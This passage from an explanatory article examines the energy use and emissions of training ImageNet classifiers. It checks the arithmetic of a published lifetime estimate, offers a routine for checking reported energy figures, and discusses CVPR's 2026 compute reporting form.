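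Making the rest of the machine also produces emissions. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* puts the emissions from making a board with eight H100s at 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per GPU. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses that figure for a French supercomputer in which every four H100s share a host computer. Making each host emits another 1,400 kg, so the GPUs account for less than a third of each machine's total. The study also counts storage, power equipment and cooling, each with its own lifetime. Divided evenly among the 1,456 GPUs, the total is 121 kg per GPU per year, or 2.8 kg for 203.5 hours of constant use. That is two and a half times the share for an A100 alone, even though this study assumes the computers last ten years.

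A carbon figure also leaves out other damage from manufacturing. For BLOOM, Falk and colleagues attribute 87% of the climate impact to electricity, even though France's supply is mostly nuclear, but over 99% of the cancer-related toxicity to manufacturing. Most of that toxicity comes from the copper in the heatsink.

### The total for all ImageNet training

Wilson and colleagues multiply an estimated number of training runs by the energy of one run:

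46,179 runs × 0.394 kWh per epoch × 300 epochs = 5.46 GWh

At 445 g/kWh, this comes to about 2,429 tonnes, as much as 514 people emit in a year at the world average per person. They obtained the number of runs in four steps:

1. Collect the papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2022, and use a language model to identify those that trained a model on ImageNet from scratch.
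2. Extend the trend in a straight line to 2023–2025.
3. Multiply each year's share of such papers by the number of publications, at any venue, that mention ImageNet.
4. Count one training run for each resulting paper.

Both mistakes are in the third step, and anyone can check them from the yearly figures in the paper's appendix.

The first problem is that the yearly shares are applied in reverse order. In 2017, 14.3% of accepted ICLR papers trained on ImageNet from scratch, and the projection for 2025 is 8.5%. But the 1,104 runs listed for 2017 are 8.5% of that year's 12,998 publications, and the 9,312 runs listed for 2025 are 14.3% of 65,124. The other years are also reversed, except 2021, which keeps its own share because it is the middle year. The correct order gives about 41,000 runs, 11% fewer than listed.

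The second mistake is larger, and it lowers the estimated number of runs instead of raising it. The 14.3% is 28 out of all 196 accepted papers, but only 75 of those mentioned ImageNet. Since the publication count includes only papers that mention ImageNet, the matching share is 28 ÷ 75 = 37.3%. For 2017 this gives 12,998 × 0.373 = 4,853 runs. The same calculation for every year gives a total of about 115,000 runs.

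| Year | Publications mentioning ImageNet | Runs as published | Runs, shares in the right order | Runs, share of papers mentioning ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12,998 | 1,104 (8.5%) | 1,859 (14.3%) | 4,853 (37.3%) |
| 2018 | 21,389 | 1,946 (9.1%) | 2,738 (12.8%) | 7,130 (33.3%) |
| 2019 | 31,538 | 3,090 (9.8%) | 3,469 (11.0%) | 9,479 (30.1%) |
| 2020 | 38,374 | 3,875 (10.1%) | 4,451 (11.6%) | 12,899 (33.6%) |
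| 2021 | 48,294 | 5,891 (12.2%) | 5,892 (12.2%) | 15,896 (32.9%) |
| 2022 | 53,825 | 6,243 (11.6%) | 5,436 (10.1%) | 14,989 (27.8%) |
| 2023 | 59,847 | 6,583 (11.0%) | 5,865 (9.8%) | 16,636 (27.8%) |
| 2024 | 63,516 | 8,130 (12.8%) | 5,780 (9.1%) | 16,749 (26.4%) |
| 2025 | 65,124 | 9,312 (14.3%) | 5,536 (8.5%) | 16,153 (24.8%) |
| Total | 394,905 | 46,179 | about 41,000 | about 114,800 |

The published yearly figures actually add up to 46,174, presumably because of rounding.

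### Is it a lower bound?

Wilson and colleagues call their result a strict lower bound. This is true only if none of the numbers they multiplied is too high, and several may be.

Applying the method consistently gives 115,000 runs, but that is not necessarily the best estimate. ICLR attracts people who invent training methods, while many papers elsewhere mention ImageNet only because they start from a model someone else trained on it. The published figure of 46,179 would be right if 11.7% of all 394,905 publications trained from scratch, but nobody has checked a sample from outside ICLR. About half of the published total also comes from the three projected years.

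One run per paper is probably far too low an estimate for papers that do train from scratch, because they usually compare several models or settings. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) argues for reporting development runs alongside the final one, since the final run alone leaves out much of the computation. The estimate also excludes work that never became a paper.

When a paper doesn't name a version of ImageNet, Wilson and colleagues assume it used the full ImageNet-1K. Some of these papers may have used a smaller version, which would take less energy to train on.

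Of the estimate's assumptions, 300 epochs per run is the most likely to be too high. The estimate applies this number to every run since 2017, but the 300-epoch recipe it cites dates from 2021. With the older 90-epoch recipe, the published number of runs would use 1.64 GWh and emit 729 tonnes.

The measured energy use was 0.394 kWh per epoch. The GPU was probably waiting for images during part of that measurement, and well-tuned machines have used a small fraction of this energy. However, many early runs used older GPUs, and models larger than ResNet-50 use more energy.

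We convert electricity use to emissions at 445 g/kWh, the world average in 2024. This is a little low for earlier years, when the average was slightly higher. The larger uncertainty is where people trained the classifiers. The 5.46 GWh would emit 928 tonnes at the European Union's 170 g/kWh and 2,893 tonnes at China's 530 g/kWh.

The published margin of error of ±2.5% does not account for any of this. It comes from one labelling mistake in a sample of 40 papers, and with a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%.

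| Number of runs | 90 epochs each | 300 epochs each |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 1.5 GWh, 650 t | 4.8 GWh, 2,160 t |
| 46,179, as published | 1.6 GWh, 730 t | 5.5 GWh, 2,430 t |
| 114,800 | 4.1 GWh, 1,810 t | 13.6 GWh, 6,040 t |

Even with 114,800 runs, the total for 90 epochs is below the published total, so the published total can't be called a strict lower bound. The true figure may well be higher, because many runs are never reported in papers, but this calculation doesn't show that it is. A few gigawatt-hours is a reasonable order of magnitude.

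Wilson and colleagues cite downloads as further evidence that they have undercounted training runs. Copies of ImageNet-1K on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had over 2.5 million downloads, about 55 times their count of runs. But one person can download a dataset many times, and many people download it to test a model rather than train one.

They also add 0.36 GWh for storage, assuming that each run keeps its own copy of the dataset for a year. If a laboratory trains twenty models from one copy, they would count that copy twenty times. Storage is only 6% of their combined total, so this assumption affects the result much less than the number of epochs does.

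### ImageNet's share of data-centre electricity

Data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to an estimate that Ferreira and colleagues cite. At that rate, they use as much electricity in about seven minutes as nine years of ImageNet training did if the training took 5.46 GWh, or in 17 minutes if it took 13.6 GWh. Data-centre use has grown since 2024, so the equivalent times are now shorter.

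Falk and colleagues use an unofficial estimate that OpenAI needed 57 million A100 GPU-hours to train GPT-4, a single large language model released in 2023. At 400 watts per GPU, that is 22.8 GWh, four times the published figure for ImageNet.

### A forecast from 2021

Emissions from training ImageNet classifiers once looked likely to grow much larger. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson and colleagues compared the accuracy of published models with the computation used to train them. They found that computation had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate would take more than 500 times as much. Extending the trend to 2025, they calculated that training a model with 5% error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month, which is about 4 million tonnes based on the city's annual emissions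 of roughly 50 million.

Patterson and colleagues argued instead, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), that efficient models, specialised processors, well-run cloud data centres and clean locations could together cut training energy by up to 100 times and emissions by up to 1,000 times. They reported that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years, and predicted that total emissions from training would fall if everyone adopted these practices.

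Thompson and colleagues' extrapolation failed on ImageNet, where nobody spent anything like $100 billion on a classifier. By 2022 the best models had reached about 91% accuracy, largely by training on billions of other images, and researchers were turning to language models. In Wilson and colleagues' data, the share of ICLR papers that trained on ImageNet from scratch fell from 14.3% in 2017 to 10.1% in 2022, although the number of such papers rose because the conference grew. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 also came to require much less energy, and Firmus did it with 1.53 kWh.

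Patterson and colleagues' broader prediction has also not come true so far. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) finds that cleaner electricity alone does not seem able to stop the exponential growth in emissions from training, and *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) concludes that these impacts are still growing. Training did become more efficient, but developers used the gains to train much larger models.

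## Reporting energy figures and checking published ones

A reader can check most published energy figures with a few divisions if the paper gives the energy, the running time and the number of images processed. If one of these is missing, a large error can go unnoticed. For example, a table reproduced in CodeCarbon's documentation lists 4.7 kWh for training a ViT-Base but omits the number of epochs, and a full training run probably uses about twenty times as much. In 2026 the computer vision conference CVPR began requiring authors to submit a form about the computing they used, but the form has no field for energy.

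### What to report

| What to report | What a reader can't work out without it |
|---|---|
| GPU model, number of GPUs and power limit | Whether the average power is possible ("V100" covers cards rated at 250 and 300 watts) |
| Dataset version and number of images | Energy per image |
| Measurement boundary | Whether the figure leaves out half the electricity |
| Tool, version and settings | Whether the total includes a default PUE, and whether the tool measured the CPU or guessed |
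| Sampling interval, or use of the energy counter | Whether gaps between readings could have distorted a short measurement |
| Precision | Which peak rate to compare the speed with (on an A100, the 16-bit peak is 16 times the ordinary 32-bit one) |
| Batch size and image size | Whether a difference in energy comes from the model or the settings |
| Time and number of epochs | Average power, throughput, and whether training finished |
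| How often validation ran, and whether the figure includes it | How much of the energy went on training |
| Number of repeats and the spread | Whether a difference of a few percent is real |
| PUE | Whether the total counts cooling once, twice or not at all |
| Carbon intensity, with its source and year | What the same run would emit on another grid |
| Energy of tuning and failed runs | What the whole project used |

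Energy use varies between repeated runs even on a machine running nothing else. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) reported an average variation of 3.5% across three repeats of the same experiments, so a single run of each of two models can't establish a 3% difference between them.

The last row can matter a lot. In the same study, running a typical recommender-system experiment once took an estimated 151 kWh, but the estimate for a whole paper was 6,048 kWh, 40 times as much. That multiplier is an informed guess based on interviews with developers and practitioners. An ImageNet project that uses a known recipe should need a much smaller one.

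All of this fits into a short paragraph. An invented example:

> We trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K (1,281,167 images, 224 pixels) for 90 epochs in mixed precision with a batch size of 256. We used one A100 with a 400 W limit, in a server running no other jobs. We measured GPU and CPU energy by reading the NVML and RAPL counters at the start and end of each epoch, excluding validation. Across three runs, an epoch used an average of 0.395 kWh (standard deviation 0.004 kWh) and took 40.7 minutes. We did not apply a PUE multiplier. Emissions were 15.8 kg per run at 445 g/kWh (IEA world average, 2024). The whole project, including tuning, used 260 kWh.

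The software versions and the per-epoch log can go in the code repository.

### A routine for checking a figure

1. **Divide energy by time to get average power.** Compare it with the combined rated power of the GPUs. A higher figure must include other equipment or a PUE, or else it is wrong. A figure close to idle power suggests that the GPU spent much of the run waiting.
2. **Divide images processed by time to get throughput.** The number of images processed is the size of the training set times the number of epochs. Compare the result with published speeds for the same model and GPU. The absolute limit is the GPU's peak calculation rate divided by three times the operations the model needs to classify one image, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic as prediction.
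3. **Divide energy by images processed to get joules per image.** On a V100 or A100, a ResNet-50 has used about 0.5 to 0.7 joules per training image for the GPU alone. With the CPUs included, Wilson and colleagues' A100 used 1.1 joules.
4. **Divide emissions by energy to get carbon intensity.** Compare it with the figure for the grid and year.

The last step can reveal an assumption that a paper doesn't state. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) estimates that using four language models to analyse papers took 42.3 kWh and emitted 21.9 kg, which implies 518 g/kWh. The paper lists carbon intensities for only two of the models, 600 and 287 g/kWh. The total matches if the higher value is also used for the other two, so the estimate is cautious.

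The routine catches large errors, such as the impossibly high GPU power in John and colleagues' benchmarks and the strangely slow MobileNet in the P100 study. It won't catch a tracker that misses a quarter of a machine's electricity, because the resulting figure is still plausible.

### Five vision transformers on V100s

Dodge and colleagues trained five sizes of vision transformer and recorded only the electricity the GPUs used. The last column of the table divides each model's energy by its training time and number of GPUs.

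| Model | GPUs | Time | Energy | Average power per GPU (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 1 V100 | 19 h | 1.7 kWh | 89 W |
| ViT-Small | 1 V100 | 19 h | 2.2 kWh | 116 W |
| ViT-Base | 1 V100 | 21 h | 4.7 kWh | 224 W |
| ViT-Large | 4 V100s | 90 h | 93.3 kWh | 259 W |
| ViT-Huge | 4 V100s | 216 h | 237.6 kWh | 275 W |

All five powers are possible for a V100 rated at 300 watts. ViT-Huge's 275 watts is too high for the 250-watt version, even allowing for a 5% sensor error.

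Throughput is harder to check because Dodge and colleagues describe the dataset only as ImageNet and don't give the number of epochs in the table or in their description of the runs. But the training time limits how many epochs were possible. If the dataset was ImageNet-1K at the usual 224 pixels, ViT-Base needs about 101 billion operations per training image. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it can process at most 1,236 images per second.

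| Assumed epochs for ViT-Base | Throughput | Energy per image | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 254 images/s | 0.88 J | Yes |
| 90 | 1,525 images/s | 0.15 J | No, above the V100's peak |
| 300 | 5,084 images/s | 0.04 J | No, four times the peak |

Even a GPU that always ran at its peak would have finished only 73 epochs in 21 hours. Training DeiT-B, which has the same architecture, took 53 hours for 300 epochs on eight GPUs, or about 250 images per second on each. A more realistic guess, then, is that Dodge and colleagues' V100 finished about 15 epochs. If so, a full 300-epoch run would have used about 94 kWh. The 4.7 kWh is a sound measurement of 21 hours of GPU work, but not of the energy needed to train a ViT-Base to its usual accuracy.

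ViT-Tiny's power draw of 89 watts suggests that the GPU was often waiting for images. In the usual versions of these models, ViT-Small needs 3.7 times as much arithmetic per image as ViT-Tiny, and ViT-Base needs 14 times as much. Yet Tiny and Small took the same time, and Base took only two hours longer. If all three trained for the same number of epochs, something other than the GPU's arithmetic limited the speed of the smaller two, most likely reading and decoding images. At 15 epochs, the machine would have supplied about 280 images per second, which is slow but believable for a computer with few CPU cores.

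Alternatively, the runs may have ended at a set time. Dodge and colleagues stopped training a large language model after eight days, when it was about 13% done, and may have cut off the vision models too. If so, the equal times mean little. The low power still suggests an underused GPU, although a model as small as ViT-Tiny may leave much of a V100 idle even when images arrive quickly.

The larger models may also have trained for different numbers of epochs. ViT-Large needs about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per image as ViT-Base but took 17 times as many GPU-hours. Its GPUs drew 259 watts, so they can't have been idle for much of that time. It probably trained for several times as many epochs, or with settings that slowed the processing of each image, so the twentyfold gap in energy isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

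Counting only the GPU also exaggerates the relative differences between the small models. Dodge and colleagues measured a server with one TITAN X while it trained a language model, and found that the GPU drew 187 watts while the CPUs and memory drew 65. If the V100 machine's CPUs and memory also drew 65 watts, ViT-Tiny would have used 2.9 kWh and ViT-Base 6.1 kWh, or 2.1 times as much, compared with 2.8 times for the GPU alone.

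A copied table can lose the notes readers need to interpret it. CodeCarbon's *Model Comparisons* reproduces the figures but omits the name of the dataset and the fact that they cover only the GPUs. It also lists 13,812 kWh for the large language model but leaves out that training stopped 13% of the way through. Dodge and colleagues estimate 103,593 kWh for the complete run.

### How often papers report energy

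Wilson and colleagues sampled ten papers on subset selection. Eight gave computational efficiency as a motive, but only six reported the time saved and one the energy saved. Wilson and colleagues chose not to name the papers but offer the list on request. With a sample of ten, the true share that reports energy savings could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the count is good evidence only that reporting energy savings is not routine in that field.

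A larger survey of language research shows that many papers omit even the hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers papers from three conferences:

| Conference | Names the GPU model | Names the model and number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP | 54.8% | 41.6% |
| ACL | 50.2% | 40.0% |
| NAACL | 31.1% | 24.6% |

A reader could therefore make even a rated-power estimate for at most about four in ten papers at these conferences, and for fewer if some of those papers omit the running time. The share may be different for vision papers.

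### What conferences ask for

The push for standard reporting goes back to Henderson and colleagues (2020), who found that results varied a good deal between measurement tools and experimental protocols, according to *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026). They also built the Experiment Impact Tracker, which *ML-EcoLyzer* (2025) describes as a framework for transparent emissions reporting in academic research. By 2022 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, was asking authors for emissions figures, but Dodge and colleagues wrote that reporting them was not yet the norm.

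CVPR went further in 2026 by making its Compute Reporting Form compulsory for every submission. It received 16,092 submissions (CVPR, 2026). Three of the six people in charge of the form, Luccioni, Schwartz and Strubell, were co-authors of Dodge's paper, according to AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*.

| Section of the form | Main fields | Required? |
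|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | CPU model and cores; GPU type, number and memory; main memory; storage; cloud or local | Yes |
| 2. Task and compute | Result and baseline; model size; hours or FLOPs; training images; epochs; batch size | No |
| 3. Development | Total hours, including tuning and failed experiments; mixed precision; use of several GPUs | No |
| 4. Logs | Anonymised training logs | No |
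| 5. Verification | Confirmation that the information is accurate; comments | Yes |

CVPR made the form mandatory, but authors who couldn't or didn't want to share their data could submit it with an explanation in the comments instead. Acceptable reasons included lack of time, company secrets and competition. Authors who filled in the first three sections could win a badge for efficiency, and those who also supplied logs could win an award for transparency.

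None of CVPR's fields covers energy, power, PUE, carbon intensity or location. CVPR lists estimating environmental impact among the uses of the data, but with only hours and a GPU model, readers have to estimate energy from the GPU's rated power, which can be wrong by 40% or more. Without the location, they can't choose a carbon intensity. An optional field for measured kilowatt-hours, with another for the measurement tool, would fix most of these problems.

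The compute fields are ambiguous too. CVPR's form combines "GPU+CPU hours" into one number without defining it, so a 100-hour job on one GPU and 16 CPU cores could count as 100, 200 or 1,700 hours. Authors who report FLOPs instead must count a multiply and an add as two operations, but the sample code for fvcore, one of the recommended programs, counts them as one operation.

The efficiency score divides total compute by the percentage improvement over a baseline, so it depends on whether the improvement is expressed in accuracy or in errors. Suppose 100 hours of training raise accuracy from 76% to 78%. That is a 2.6% improvement in accuracy, or 38 hours per percent. It is also an 8.3% reduction in errors, from 24% to 22%, or 12 hours per percent.

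A completed form published with a workshop paper shows how little the required part can contain. It lists one A100, PyTorch and 16-bit precision, but the hours, epochs and batch size are blank. A reader could work out the GPU's maximum power from it, but not the energy used.

In its programme, CVPR (2026) promised highlights at the conference and a full report afterwards. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), a newsletter by someone who attended, reports that the main result at the conference in June was that papers with more GPUs were much more likely to be accepted. It gives no figures. It attributes the result to more GPUs allowing more experiments, and so more chances to find something that works. Well-funded groups may also have more staff and experience, so the correlation doesn't show that extra GPUs by themselves get papers accepted.

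The compute form may not last. CVPR called the 2026 scheme experimental. In its 2027 author guidelines, the summary of reasons for rejecting a paper without review includes a missing statement on the use of language models but not a missing compute form.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Rough energy figures take only a few lines of code to record, though some researchers see reporting as one more chore. CVPR estimates that the required sections take five minutes and the main optional one another 10 to 15, and it accepts estimates based on cloud bills or cluster logs. Wilson and colleagues add that trackers make energy easy to record, and that people once raised similar objections to releasing code. A careful measurement takes about a day, which is too much to demand of every paper but reasonable for one that claims to save energy.

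A more serious problem is that reported energies are hard to compare. Two groups can train the same ResNet-50 and report energies that differ tenfold because their hardware, software and measurement boundaries differ. A kilowatt-hour figure alone doesn't carry over between machines, although Wilson and colleagues want leaderboards to include it for that purpose. It is most useful for comparing a new method with a baseline on the same machine. Publishing the hours, hardware and operation count with it lets other people redo the estimate for their own equipment.

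Reporting could also hurt laboratories with little money. In John and colleagues' tests, an H100 trained a ResNet-50 about twice as fast as an A100. On CVPR's score, a group with H100s would look about twice as efficient as a group with A100s doing the same work. CVPR compares papers only within similar task categories, which doesn't correct for differences in hardware.

CVPR's main safeguard is that reviewers don't see the forms, so that the size of a group's budget doesn't affect acceptance. The organisers also say that a strong link between compute and acceptance could support the case for giving poorer institutions more computing power. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people could use environmental arguments to justify restricting who gets to do research. They reject that use and argue that cheaper experiments let more people take part. An efficiency award would be fairer to groups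 with old GPUs if it were based on each group's saving over a baseline run on its own machine rather than on total hours.
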